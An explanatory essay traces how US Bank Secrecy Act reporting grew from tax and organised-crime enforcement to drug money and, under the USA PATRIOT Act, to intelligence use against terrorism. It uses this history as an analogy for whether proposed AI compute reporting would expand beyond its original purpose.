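# How bank reporting spread from drug money to terrorism and sanctions, and whether AI compute reporting would spread too

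## How did American bank reporting work before 2001, and what was it for?

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, since amended, requires American financial institutions to keep records and to report many of their customers' transactions to the federal government. Congress wrote it with tax evaders, secret Swiss accounts and organized crime in mind. The government turned the same reports against drug money in the 1980s and against terrorism in 2001, and later used them to look for sanctions evasion, breaches of export controls and unauthorized immigration. This is purpose expansion, the use of data or powers created for one stated purpose to serve another. The same could happen with compute reporting, which some people who worry about rogue AI (an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not authorize) want governments to require. AI developers, chip sellers or data centers would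 have to tell a government who uses how much compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, often counted in floating-point operations. The question is whether governments would use these reports only to guard against rogue AI, or would extend them to export control, industrial policy and law enforcement, as the American government extended bank reports to new purposes.

### One cash deposit and one suspicious wire

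Suppose a restaurant owner brought $12,000 in cash to her bank in 1997. Because the sum exceeded $10,000, the bank had to file a currency transaction report, even if nobody there suspected her of anything. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the form listed the name, address, occupation and social security number of the person at the counter, the same details for anyone that person was acting for, the amount and denominations of the cash, the identification shown, and the name of the bank. The bank sent the form to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The regulations allowed the bank to tell her about the report but did not require it to.

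A supermarket that deposited this much cash every day would have produced a useless report every day, so the Treasury allowed exemptions. Under the original rule, a bank could leave out an established customer whose cash dealings were customary for its business. The bank decided who qualified and had to name exempted customers to the Treasury only on demand, an arrangement that later caused trouble in Boston.

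The restaurant owner could not legally avoid the report by depositing $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday. Splitting a transaction to avoid a report, called structuring, has been a federal crime since 1986, even when the money was earned legally. In 1994 Congress made it explicit that people can be prosecuted for structuring even if they don't know it is illegal, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Casting a Wide Net*.

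The Act left the reporting threshold to the Secretary of the Treasury, and a 1972 Treasury regulation set it at $10,000. The Treasury has not raised it since. In about 2015 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that $10,000 in 1970 was equivalent to $60,000 at the time of its estimate. Consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then, so the 2026 equivalent is over $80,000. Few people carried $10,000 in cash in 1970, but it is now the price of a used car. Inflation has cut the threshold to about an eighth of its original real value, without a vote in Congress or a new rule.

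Now suppose that another customer of the same bank, a firm that sells garden furniture, wires $40,000 to a company abroad with which it has never dealt. No cash changes hands, so the bank files no currency transaction report. Its staff must instead ask whether the payment looks suspicious. The Congressional Research Service, in *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001*, set out the test that had applied since April 1996. The transaction must involve at least $5,000, and the bank must suspect one of the following:

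- the money comes from illegal activity;
- the customer is trying to hide money that does, or to evade the BSA's requirements;
- the transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose;
- the transaction is not of a sort in which this customer would normally engage, and the bank, having examined the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation.

If any of these holds, the bank files a suspicious activity report. The report is confidential, so the furniture firm does not learn of it. Under the last two conditions, an odd and unexplained payment is enough, even if the bank has no particular crime in mind.

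The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that collects these reports and gives other agencies access to them. If the bank decides the wire is innocent, it files nothing but still keeps a record of the payment. Regulations from the 1970s required banks to keep records of transfers abroad of more than $10,000, generally for five years, and a 1992 act added verification and recordkeeping requirements for wire transfers.

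The difference between a record and a report matters throughout the later history of bank reporting. Banks keep records in their own files, and officials need a subpoena or some other form of legal process to get them. Banks send reports to the government routinely, without a judge or prosecutor having to ask.

Under its regulation of the early 1970s, the Treasury could pass a report to another federal department only if the head of that department asked in writing and named the information wanted, the investigation it was for and the official need. The recipients had to keep the report confidential and use it only for purposes connected with that investigation. This was a kind of use limit (a legal or technical rule that confines data to the purpose for which they were collected). It tied each disclosure to one investigation, but that investigation could be about any subject as long as it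 was a criminal, tax or regulatory one.

Twenty years later, access was far wider. *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr* (2012), a conference speech by FinCEN's director in 2012, describes how FinCEN set up Project Gateway in 1993, which let state and local police use its reports in their own investigations. By 1994, 45 states and the District of Columbia had begun using it. That year FinCEN also let designated staff of other law enforcement agencies work with the data at its offices. A state detective in 1997 could therefore get the restaurant owner's report while investigating an offense unrelated to federal tax.

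### What Congress wanted in 1970

The Bank Secrecy Act's popular name is misleading, because Congress wanted to get around the secrecy laws of other countries, especially Switzerland, and to fill a gap in the records of American banks. Some of the larger banks had stopped photocopying the checks drawn on them, and the government feared losing evidence it had long relied on. Wright Patman, the congressman who wrote the House bill, said its recordkeeping provisions came from the Justice Department and the IRS.

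The House committee used stronger language about the foreign half of the problem. In passages that the Supreme Court quoted in *Shultz*, it listed what Americans did with secret foreign accounts: they evaded income tax, hid assets, bought gold, broke securities laws, financed corporate takeovers from questionable sources, banked black-market profits from Vietnam and stole from defense and foreign-aid funds. The committee wrote that the accounts were also the financial underpinning of organized crime in the United States. It gave particular attention to tax. It complained that only the wealthy had the convenience of a Swiss account, and cited a former federal prosecutor's view that secret accounts were the largest single tax loophole in American law. The quoted passages mention drugs once, in a phrase about criminals engaged in "illegal gambling, skimming, and narcotics traffic". In the Senate,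 William Proxmire said his version aimed to reduce white-collar crime.

Before the 1970 Act, banks had been reporting unusual cash transactions to the Treasury for nearly 30 years, under regulations that rested partly on the Trading with the Enemy Act and the First War Powers Act of 1941. The early rules covered $1,000 or more in notes of $50 and upward, or $10,000 in any notes, where the bank judged the sum out of line with the customer's ordinary business. By 1959 the Treasury was describing the reports as of great value to law enforcement. The 1970 Act gave the practice a firmer legal basis and more definite standards.

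The purpose clause of the Bank Secrecy Act calls for records and reports that have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". This test of usefulness limited how much the government could collect. An early draft would have made banks copy every item they received for collection or payment, but the final Act required only the copies that the Secretary of the Treasury found highly useful. After a task force studied the matter, the Treasury exempted checks of $100 or less, which an official estimated would cover about 90 percent of personal checks.

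The clause did much less to limit how the government could use the information. It names three kinds of proceeding but no specific offense, so records can qualify by being useful in investigating any crime, whether cocaine sales or hidden Swiss accounts. The wording doesn't cover intelligence work, which Congress had to add in 2001. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act*, a compilation of the current statute, still contains the 1970 wording in the part on recordkeeping, while the part on reports has a newer and much longer list of purposes.

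Five years after the Act passed, the Supreme Court still saw it as a tax measure. In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), a dispute about an IRS summons, the Court observed that Congress had required banks to report large cash transactions and foreign dealings because it found this information very likely to help enforce the tax laws.

### Why the courts allowed it

In June 1972, two months after the Treasury issued its first regulations, a group including the California Bankers Association, a national bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in federal court in San Francisco. Their main claim rested on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. They argued that a bank that keeps and hands over records under government orders is acting as the government's agent in searching its own customers.

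The trial court let most of the Act stand but struck down the domestic reporting provisions. The Treasury had so far required reports only of cash transactions above $10,000, but the Act let it demand reports on almost any transaction, of any size, from the customer as well as the bank. The judges held that this power was an unreasonable search on its face.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the lower court should have judged only the regulations in force, not those the Treasury might one day write, because the Act imposed no duties until the Treasury issued regulations. He found the existing regulations reasonable as far as the banks were concerned, because a bank is a party to its customers' transactions, earns money from them, and as a corporation has no unqualified right to conduct its affairs in secret.

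None of the depositors had alleged a cash transaction above $10,000, so the Court held that they lacked standing to challenge the domestic reports. It called the ACLU's fear for its members' privacy speculative. Rehnquist added in a footnote that he did not mean to imply that such claims would succeed if a suitable plaintiff brought them. The Court therefore upheld the BSA without deciding whether the cash reports violate the rights of the people they describe.

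Because the majority looked only at the government's present demands, it could not weigh the risk that the government would later demand more or use the information for other purposes. Justice Powell, with Justice Blackmun's agreement, joined the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions" for him. He wrote that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that the Act let officials see the reports without going to a judge. Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought the Act had already gone too far and made banks spy on their customers.

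Two years later a bootlegger's case settled the legal status of bank records. In January 1973 firemen at a burning warehouse in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents subpoenaed the two banks where the tenant, Mitch Miller, had accounts. The banks showed the agents microfilm that the BSA required them to keep, gave them copies, and did not tell Miller. Prosecutors used copies of his checks at trial. An appeals court held that the subpoenas were defective and that the evidence should have been excluded.

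The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *United States v. Miller* (1976). It held that the documents were the banks' business records, not Miller's private papers. He had given the information to the banks voluntarily, in the ordinary course of business, and anyone who reveals his affairs to another person risks that person passing them to the government. Justice Powell, writing for the Court, applied this rule even when someone gives the information "on the assumption that it will be used only for a limited purpose". The Constitution therefore does not limit how the government uses bank records, and any limit has to come from Congress.

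Powell did not withdraw his earlier warning. He noted that the agents in Georgia had used narrowly directed subpoenas, which carry legal restraints, rather than conducting a wide-ranging inquiry at officials' discretion. That leaves some room to argue that routine reports differ from subpoenaed records, but the argument has not become much stronger since. When the Court gave constitutional protection to mobile-phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it expressly left *Miller* standing, reasoning that checks and deposit slips hold only limited types of personal information. Wostbrock's *Miller in a Cashless Society* objects that this picture of bank records is outdated now that people pay for so much electronically.

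Congress reacted quickly to *Miller*. In June 1977, Representative John Cavanaugh and eleven colleagues introduced a bill that became the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The privacy group EPIC, in *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, summarizes the general rule that a federal agency must give a customer notice and a chance to object before a bank discloses the customer's records. Under the U.S. Code, an agency using an administrative subpoena must have reason to believe that the records are relevant to a legitimate inquiry. By the day the bank receives the subpoena, the agency must also serve or mail the customer a copy, with a notice that describes the inquiry "with reasonable specificity". If the law had existed in 1973 and the agents had used this type of subpoena, Miller would have known about it and could have gone to court.

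The 1978 act restored only limited protection. It binds federal agencies, not state ones. More important, it exempts information that a bank must report under another federal law, which covers the currency transaction report and, later, the suspicious activity report. It therefore doesn't stop the bank from reporting the restaurant owner's $12,000 deposit. The act's procedure applies only when an official asks for records, but banks file these reports without being asked. According to Access Reports, a newsletter on information law, Congress also amended the act in the later 1980s to let agencies postpone the notice in investigations of drug trafficking and espionage.

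### How drug money took the system over

For its first fifteen years, the Bank Secrecy Act was weakly enforced, and its purpose clause was so broad that the offices that used it most could shape how it was used. By 1983, drug prosecutors were using it. That October, the Justice Department's Criminal Division published a guide to the Act as a monograph of its Narcotic and Dangerous Drug Section, according to the notes to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

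The Act became famous through a case against the First National Bank of Boston, the largest bank in New England. On 7 February 1985 the bank pleaded guilty to a felony charge of willfully failing to report to the government $1.22 billion in cash dealings with nine foreign banks. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described the $500,000 fine as the largest yet for a violation of the currency laws, and it came to about four cents for every hundred dollars unreported. In *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*, the Christian Science Monitor reported the bank's defense that its staff had misread a five-year-old regulation. Much of the cash had come from European banks in notes of $20 or less.

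A second disclosure, that the bank had also taken $7.3 million in cash over four years from relatives of Gennaro Angiulo, did more damage. Law enforcement officials regarded Angiulo as the head of New England's most powerful crime network. The bank had filed no reports because a branch manager had put the family on the list of exempt customers, which was meant for businesses with a steady flow of cash. At a Senate hearing in March, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Senators Assail 'Abysmal' Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering*, the bank's chairman called this "an honest mistake" and very poor judgment. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, admitted that many of his examiners were not fully familiar with the reporting law. He could not explain why examiners in Massachusetts had ignored warnings from other Treasury officials in 1982.

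The Bank of Boston case was not mainly about drugs. It concerned European banks and an alleged Mafia family, close to the targets Congress had in mind in 1970. The link to narcotics was weaker. Senate investigators had earlier examined the accounts of a Bank of Boston subsidiary for a report on international drug-money laundering, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*. But the scandal broke while the federal government was building its "War on Drugs", and its political use was in drug policy.

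Banks immediately began filing more reports. The IRS received 68,218 currency transaction reports in January 1985. A year later it was receiving more than 270,000 a month, according to *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Neither the law nor the threshold had changed. Early in 1986 the Treasury fined Bank of America $4.75 million for 17,000 violations, more than nine times the Boston penalty. *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*, also in the Los Angeles Times, described the Act as a tool against the laundering of cash from "drug smuggling and other illegal activities". The description didn't mention tax, although the reports still went to the tax authority.

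Until 1986, a bank that took in drug cash and reported it had met its duties under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), and federal law had no separate crime of money laundering. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, part of that year's Anti-Drug Abuse Act, created one. It became a crime to conduct a financial transaction knowing that it involved the proceeds of crime, if the money came from one of a list of specified illegal activities, or to knowingly spend more than $10,000 of such proceeds. The act also banned structuring, allowed the government to confiscate property over BSA violations, and directed banks to set up internal compliance procedures. In its timeline of these laws, FinCEN attributes the 1986 act to law enforcement's search for "new weapons to combat drug trafficking".

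The Bipartisan Policy Center also links the act to the drug war and to the prosecution of a New England bank. Its footnote cites Bank of New England, but a court did not decide that appeal until 1987, so the Boston plea of 1985 fits the order of events better.

The steps of the next ten years filled in the machinery:

- In 1988 another drug law brought car dealers and real estate closings under the reporting rules and made banks check the identity of anyone buying money orders and similar instruments for more than $3,000 in cash.
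- In 1990 Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady created FinCEN, to give investigators one central store of financial intelligence in place of the unconnected databases that each agency kept.
- In 1992 the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act required suspicious activity reports.
- In 1994 Congress told money transmitters and similar businesses to register, and the Treasury merged its enforcement office for the BSA into FinCEN, which from then on wrote the rules as well as analyzing the data.

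FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* gives the requirements of each of the acts in this series.

The suspicious activity report came into use four years after the statute behind it. Before then, banks that suspected a crime had to send several copies of a criminal referral form to their regulator and to law enforcement agencies, and the government also encouraged them to file a currency report with a box ticked to mark it "suspicious". Investigators struggled to match up the copies. FinCEN proposed a single form and database in September 1995, and the rule took effect on 1 April 1996. The Treasury presented it as a move away from the mechanical reporting of millions of cash transactions toward fewer and more significant reports. But banks kept filing currency transaction reports, and Freis put the average at about 14 million a year over the nine years before his 2012 speech.

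The 1970 purpose clause already allowed bank reports to be used against drug traffickers, because it covered criminal investigations, and the House committee had mentioned narcotics. But this was a new use compared with what the law's sponsors and the agencies that asked for it had wanted, which was evidence against tax evaders and white-collar criminals. The rules, penalties and central agency of the resulting system were shaped mostly by the fight against drug trafficking. Nobody had to argue for this change, because the clause had never excluded anything prosecutors wanted to do. The 1986 act could therefore add crimes and duties on banks without amending it.

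### The rule that the public stopped

In 1998 the federal agencies that supervise banks tried to extend banks' duties by proposing a regulation called "Know Your Customer". Know-your-customer checks require a seller to establish who its customers are and, in stricter versions, who owns them. The proposal would also have required banks to find out where each customer's money came from, work out which transactions were normal for that customer, and monitor the account for departures from that pattern. The agencies invited comments, the public protested, and the agencies withdrew the proposal in 1999.

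The 1998 proposal drew protest even though much of the duty already existed by implication. Since 1996 banks had been required to report transactions that were not of the sort a customer would normally make, and they could hardly do so without some idea of what was normal for that customer. Few depositors had noticed. The 1998 proposal probably drew more attention because it made clear that banks would draw up a picture of every account holder's finances, whereas the 1996 rule referred to suspicious transactions, which most people expect never to make.

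The withdrawal left existing rules in force. Banks went on filing both reports, and FinCEN kept adding to the types of businesses that had to file them. A rule in 2000 extended suspicious activity reports to money transmitters and sellers of money orders. Congress passed a modest act in 1998 on anti-money-laundering strategy and the training of bank examiners. Larger money laundering proposals came before several Congresses but, the Congressional Research Service found, lacked the votes until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within weeks of the attacks, Congress revived customer identification, this time in a statute.

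## What did Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act change?

Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, amended the laws against money laundering. President Bush signed the Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Title III let intelligence agencies read bank reports that the government had until then collected for criminal, tax and regulatory cases. This is the clearest expansion of the Bank Secrecy Act's purpose in the law's history. Much of the rest of Title III came from proposals that Congress had considered before the attacks, for reasons that had little to do with terrorism.

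### Where the text came from

On August 3, 2001, Senators Carl Levin (D-Michigan) and Charles Grassley (R-Iowa) introduced the Money Laundering Abatement Act (S. 1371). Levin chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had spent three years studying how foreign customers moved money through American banks. It held six days of hearings and published two major reports, one with case studies of ten offshore banks. *U.S. Introduces Anti-Money Laundering Bill* (Zagaris 2001) describes the bill's main elements. The bill would have made it a crime to launder the proceeds of foreign corruption, barred American banks from serving "shell banks" with no physical presence in any country, and required closer checks on wealthy foreign customers and risky foreign banks. It would also have let the government confiscate money in foreign banks' American accounts under the same rules as other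 deposits. None of these measures was specific to terrorism.

An older proposal had also failed to become law. In June 2000 the House Banking Committee approved, by 31 votes to 1, a bill much like one that Senator John Kerry had introduced.

The Bush administration did not ask for these measures in the anti-terrorism proposal it gave Congress on September 19. In the final debate, Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the Senate's negotiations, listed money laundering among Congress's additions (Congressional Record, *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*, 2001). The Senate Banking Committee heard witnesses on September 26 and approved a bill by 21 to 0 on October 4. This became Title III of S. 1510, the Senate's anti-terrorism bill, which passed by 96 to 1 on October 11. The House passed its own money laundering bill, H.R. 3004, by 412 to 1 on October 17, and negotiators then merged the two texts.

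Levin told the Senate which provisions he had written and which came from others (Congressional Record, 2001). His account and the descriptions of the earlier bills show where most of the main sections originated.

| Section | Subject | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 311 | Treasury's power to restrict foreign banks and countries | Probably the Kerry bill and the House committee's bill of 2000 |
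| 312 | Checks on foreign banks and wealthy foreign customers | Levin–Grassley bill, August 2001 |
| 313 | Ban on accounts for shell banks | Levin–Grassley bill, August 2001 |
| 314 | Sharing suspects' names with banks | In the Senate committee's bill by October 4, 2001 |
| 319 | Confiscation and subpoenas through foreign banks' American accounts | Confiscation from the Levin–Grassley bill |
| 326 | Checking customers' identity | Michael Oxley, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee |
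| 352 | Compliance programs at all financial institutions | Paul Sarbanes, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee |
| 358 | Intelligence agencies' access to bank reports | In both chambers' bills in October 2001 |

The origin of Section 311 is inferred. Levin did not claim the section as his, and Sarbanes said the committee had built on two proposals, Levin's and Kerry's.

Section 358, the part that matters most for purpose expansion, seems to have been new. Zagaris did not mention intelligence agencies in his summary of the August bill. *Senate Banking Committee Advances Anti-Money Laundering Bill* (McConnell, 2001) reports that by October 4 the Senate committee's bill let regulators share information about suspects with those agencies. A draft of the Senate bill on the website of CDT, a digital-rights group, has a section on the subject under another number, and *House Report 107-250*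 shows that H.R. 3004 does too. Congress therefore considered the change in who could read bank reports for only a few weeks, after considering the rules on foreign banks for years.

### Reaching foreign banks through their dollar accounts

A foreign bank can handle dollars for its customers without a branch in the United States by opening an account, called a correspondent account, at an American bank and making their payments through it. The American bank has the foreign bank as its customer and may know nothing about the people whose money passes through the account.

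Suppose a bank on a small island keeps $5 million in a correspondent account at a New York bank. Section 312 requires the New York bank to have procedures for detecting money laundering through the account. It must do more if the island bank has an offshore license, which bars it from doing business with citizens of the place that issued the license or in the local currency. It must also do more if the Treasury, or an international body to which the United States belongs, has singled out the island for weak controls. In either case, the New York bank must find out who owns the island bank, watch the account more closely, and ask whether the island bank lets other foreign banks use the account.

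Section 312 has similar rules for private banking accounts, which hold at least $1 million for a foreigner and are assigned to a bank employee. The American bank must take reasonable steps to learn who really owns the money and where it came from, and must examine the account more closely if the customer is a senior foreign politician or a relative or close associate of one. Some financial firms objected that real owners can be hard to identify. Levin replied that Switzerland already made account holders sign a document, Form A, that named the real owner. Congress had passed the BSA thirty years earlier partly because Swiss banks hid this information.

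Section 313 bars American banks and securities firms from holding correspondent accounts for shell banks. Sarbanes explained that such a bank has no office where an official could inspect documents or freeze funds. American firms must also take reasonable steps to stop shell banks from using another foreign bank's account. The ban exempts a shell that belongs to a bank with a physical presence, if that bank's regulator supervises both.

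Section 319 let the government use correspondent accounts to reach money and records abroad. If a swindler in Ohio deposits $1 million of stolen money in the island bank, American prosecutors can treat the deposit as if he had made it in the United States. They can take up to $1 million from the island bank's account in New York without tracing those particular dollars back to the swindler. The Attorney General can suspend the case if it is unfair or conflicts with foreign law.

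The same section lets the Attorney General or the Secretary of the Treasury subpoena the island bank's records relating to its New York account, including those it keeps at home. If the island bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena, the New York bank must close the account within ten business days of being told to, or pay $10,000 a day. A foreign bank that relies on its home country's secrecy law can therefore lose its access to dollars.

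### Section 311: a power between a warning and a ban

Before 2001, if the Treasury thought a foreign bank or country was helping money launderers, it could issue an advisory, which warned American banks but required nothing of them. The government's only other option was to impose full economic sanctions, which cut off financial and trade relations. Stuart Eizenstat, who had been Deputy Secretary of the Treasury under President Clinton, told the Senate Banking Committee that the Treasury needed something in between.

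Section 311 supplied it. The Secretary of the Treasury must first find that a foreign country, a foreign bank, a type of account or a class of transactions is "of primary money laundering concern". The Secretary makes this finding after consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. For a country, the factors include the involvement of organized crime or terrorists, bank secrecy laws, official corruption, and whether the country has a treaty with the United States on legal assistance. The Secretary can then order American financial institutions to take one or more of five special measures:

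1. keep extra records or file extra reports on particular transactions;
2. identify the foreign owners behind certain accounts;
3. identify a foreign bank's customers who can draw directly on its American account (a "payable-through" account);
4. identify a foreign bank's customers whose business passes through its correspondent account;
5. refuse to open or keep correspondent or payable-through accounts, or accept them only on conditions.

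The more severe measures have stricter procedural limits. An order imposing any of the first four lapses after 120 days unless the Treasury issues a regulation. The Treasury can impose the fifth only by regulation, and must also consult the Chairman of the Federal Reserve. It must consider whether other countries have taken similar action, whether American banks would be at a significant competitive disadvantage, and how the measure would affect the international payment system.

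Four of the five measures therefore require financial institutions to collect information, and only the fifth cuts anyone off from US banks. None of them requires a criminal charge, a conviction or any link to terrorism. This made Section 311 useful for foreign policy, although Congress had described it as a defense against money launderers.

### Identity checks and shared names

Section 326 gave the Treasury and the other financial regulators a year to write minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. Banks would have to verify each new customer's identity, keep records of how they did so, and check government lists of known or suspected terrorists. The section is narrower than the Know Your Customer rule that regulators withdrew in 1999, because it covers only identity. Of the main provisions, only Section 312 requires banks to ask about the source of a customer's funds,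 and only for rich foreigners.

Section 352 required every financial institution to set up an anti-money-laundering program with written internal policies, a compliance officer, regular staff training and an independent audit. The 1986 act had already required banks to adopt internal procedures, so Section 352 mattered most to other kinds of firms. Sarbanes said the rules should vary with a firm's size and risks, but small firms should not be entirely exempt.

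Until 2001, most information had flowed from banks to the government. Section 314 required the Treasury to write rules encouraging law enforcement agencies and regulators to give banks the names of people and organizations reasonably suspected, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. Banks could then look for those names among their customers. After notifying the Treasury, banks could also share suspicions with each other, and the section protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

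In this section, which the U.S. Code's *Declaration of purpose* (2002) reproduces in a note, Congress allowed financial institutions to use the information they receive only for "identifying and reporting on activities that may involve terrorist acts or money laundering". For example, a bank couldn't use a name from the police to reject a mortgage application for commercial reasons.

The limit applies only to financial institutions, so Section 314 does not restrict what officials may do with a bank's report of a match. The limit also depends on what counts as money laundering, which the same Act broadened. The crime must involve money from a listed offense, and Section 315 expanded the list to include bribery of public officials, theft of public funds, violent crime, computer fraud, firearms offenses and certain export control violations, among others. When Congress adds a crime to the list,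 banks may use shared names to look for its proceeds, even though Section 314 itself has not changed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001) lists the export-control violations among offenses under foreign law, while Sarbanes described them to the Senate as violations of American export controls. Either way, Congress had linked money laundering law to export controls years before anyone used bank reports to look for smuggled computer chips.

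### Section 358: new readers for old reports

Section 358 kept the sentence in the U.S. Code that states what the BSA's reports and records are for and added new wording to the end.

| | Clause until October 26, 2001 | Clause after that date |
|---|---|---|
| How useful the information must be | "a high degree of usefulness" | unchanged |
| Use by investigators, tax officials and regulators | "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings" | unchanged |
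| Use by intelligence agencies | none | "intelligence or counterintelligence activities, including analysis, to protect against international terrorism" |

Giving material support to terrorists was already a federal crime, so FBI agents investigating it could use bank reports under the clause's words "criminal investigations". The amendment mattered to agencies that gather intelligence but do not prosecute. Leahy reminded the Senate that the 1947 law that created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) denied it police and subpoena powers. The CIA could not make a bank hand over a customer's records, but after Section 358 it could read information that other agencies had required the bank to report.

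The new words also describe a different kind of work. An investigation or proceeding usually concerns a particular suspect or offense, but intelligence analysis can start without either, for example by searching many reports for patterns that might point to a terrorist network. Under its regulation of the early 1970s, the Treasury released reports to other departments for a named investigation, but this kind of search has no investigation to name.

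The addition lets intelligence agencies use the reports, but only to protect against international terrorism. The clause does not mention other subjects of intelligence work, such as foreign governments' weapons programs or trade secrets. Congress put no such limit on police and prosecutors, who can use the reports as freely as before.

Congress had to amend several other provisions to make the new purpose work. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 358 authorized the Treasury to refer suspicious activity reports to intelligence agencies and allowed the release of other information collected under the BSA. It also changed two privacy laws, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit bureaus' files on consumers. The Service's *Terrorism Legislation* (2001) described the combined effect as greater access to financial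 records for intelligence agencies.

The last subsection of Section 358 applied the amendments to reports filed and records kept "on, before, or after" October 26, 2001. From then on, an intelligence analyst working on terrorism could read the bank's report on the restaurant owner's 1997 deposit of $12,000, or a suspicious activity report on the garden furniture firm.

The new access covered reports that banks had filed before the Act took effect. Congress probably chose to include them because investigators in October 2001 wanted to know how money had moved before the attacks and needed the old reports to find out. Millions of reports immediately gained a new use that a customer who had read the law carefully in 1997 could not have foreseen. Under *United States v. Miller*, she would have had little chance of stopping it in court.

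Two other provisions gave some privacy protection. Section 351 barred officials from disclosing suspicious activity reports except as part of their duties. Section 361 told the Treasury to write procedures on who could see FinCEN's data and how they could use it. The procedures also had to screen out information closely tied to the exercise of constitutional rights, such as political or religious activity. Congress left the details to the Treasury, which ran the database.

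### The same forms from more firms

Congress kept the reporting threshold at $10,000 for currency transaction reports. For suspicious activity reports, it kept the thresholds at $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for money transmitters. Banks still filed the same two kinds of report, and FinCEN still managed access to the data. Congress did give a statute to FinCEN, which the Treasury had created as an office by administrative order, and made it a bureau. It also added support for intelligence work against international terrorism to FinCEN's duties and required the Treasury to set up a secure network for electronic filing within nine months.

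Title III brought more businesses into the system, however:

- Section 321 added credit unions, commodity brokers, commodity trading advisors and the operators of commodity funds to the statute's list of financial institutions.
- Section 356 ordered the Treasury to make securities brokers and dealers file suspicious activity reports, with final rules by July 1, 2002.
- Section 359 covered informal money-transfer networks such as hawala, in which brokers in different countries settle debts with each other so that a customer can send money abroad without a bank.
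- Section 365 required any other trade or business that received more than $10,000 in cash to report it to FinCEN, once the Treasury had written regulations.

The Treasury could have covered some of these firms without a new law. The Bank Secrecy Act already let it designate any business whose cash transactions would be highly useful in criminal, tax or regulatory matters, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not used this power broadly. In 2001 Congress named the businesses itself and set deadlines.

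### The case for the law and the objections

Supporters argued that terrorists need money and that weak controls let them move it through American banks. Sarbanes called money laundering the "transmission belt" that carries resources to terrorists. He and Levin cited a boast by Osama bin Laden that his educated young recruits knew the cracks in the Western financial system as well as the lines in their own hands. Michael Chertoff, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, testified that the government was "fighting with outdated weapons in the money-laundering arena".

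In the findings that open Title III, Congress put money laundering at 2 to 5 percent of the world's economic output, or at least $600 billion a year, an estimate it attributed to the International Monetary Fund. It called money laundering critical to the financing of terrorism but did not estimate how much money terrorists used or how much of it passed through American banks. Another of its stated purposes was to stop corrupt foreign officials from using the American financial system for personal gain, a concern Levin had before the attacks.

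The attacks were an opportunity for people who had long wanted stricter banking laws. Sarbanes quoted a Washington Post column by Jim Hoagland, who wrote that the crisis gave Washington a chance to make banks clean up practices they tolerated or encouraged. Sarbanes said the money laundering title "should have been done a long time ago" and answered the charge of haste by pointing to the years of committee work behind it. This defense holds for the sections on foreign banks but is weak for Section 358, which had little of that history.

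Leahy, who supported the Act, gave the most detailed warning about sharing information with intelligence agencies. He spoke mainly about provisions outside Title III that let investigators pass on wiretap evidence, grand jury testimony and other material from criminal cases. He pointed out that such files contain a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong, including witnesses and suspects whom the police later clear. He recalled a 1970s Senate inquiry, led by Frank Church, which found that the FBI had built massive files on Americans' political opinions and lawful activities. He said there would be far less controversy if Congress limited the sharing to information about terrorism or espionage.

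Section 358 comes close to meeting Leahy's test, since it lets intelligence agencies use bank reports only against international terrorism. His other point still applies, because most people named in currency transaction reports have done nothing except handle a lot of cash.

Senator Russell Feingold proposed an amendment to keep existing federal and state limits on law enforcement's access to personal records, especially medical and financial ones. Levin voted for it although he had written much of Title III, but the Senate rejected it. According to McConnell, the Senate committee's bill also included a smaller safeguard, which would have added groups that advocate financial privacy to the advisory body on the BSA, but the Congressional Research Service's summary of the final title lists no such provision.

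Congress was more cautious about the new surveillance powers elsewhere in the Act. Most of the wiretapping provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Under Title III's review clause, the title, including intelligence agencies' access to bank reports, would continue unless Congress passed a joint resolution to end it in October 2004 or later. Such a resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, just as an ordinary repeal does, so the clause added little except a promise that Congress would consider the resolution quickly.

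## Did reports designed for drug money help against terrorism?

Banks' reports rarely led officials to terrorists they did not already know about. Banks' ordinary customer records were more useful, because investigators could search them for people they already suspected. The best evidence comes from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks, whose staff went through the hijackers' bank statements (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, 2004).

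### Why terrorist money is harder to see

A drug dealer's money is already the product of a crime when it reaches a bank. It arrives as large amounts of cash, which the dealer needs to turn into something easier to spend and harder to trace. A bank can notice this and report it as a large cash deposit, structuring or suspicious activity. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, the chapter on banks in the 9/11 Commission's monograph, judged the system reasonably effective against money laundering if banks and officials applied it well. Many launderers had gone back to smuggling cash across the border or had moved to less regulated money transmitters.

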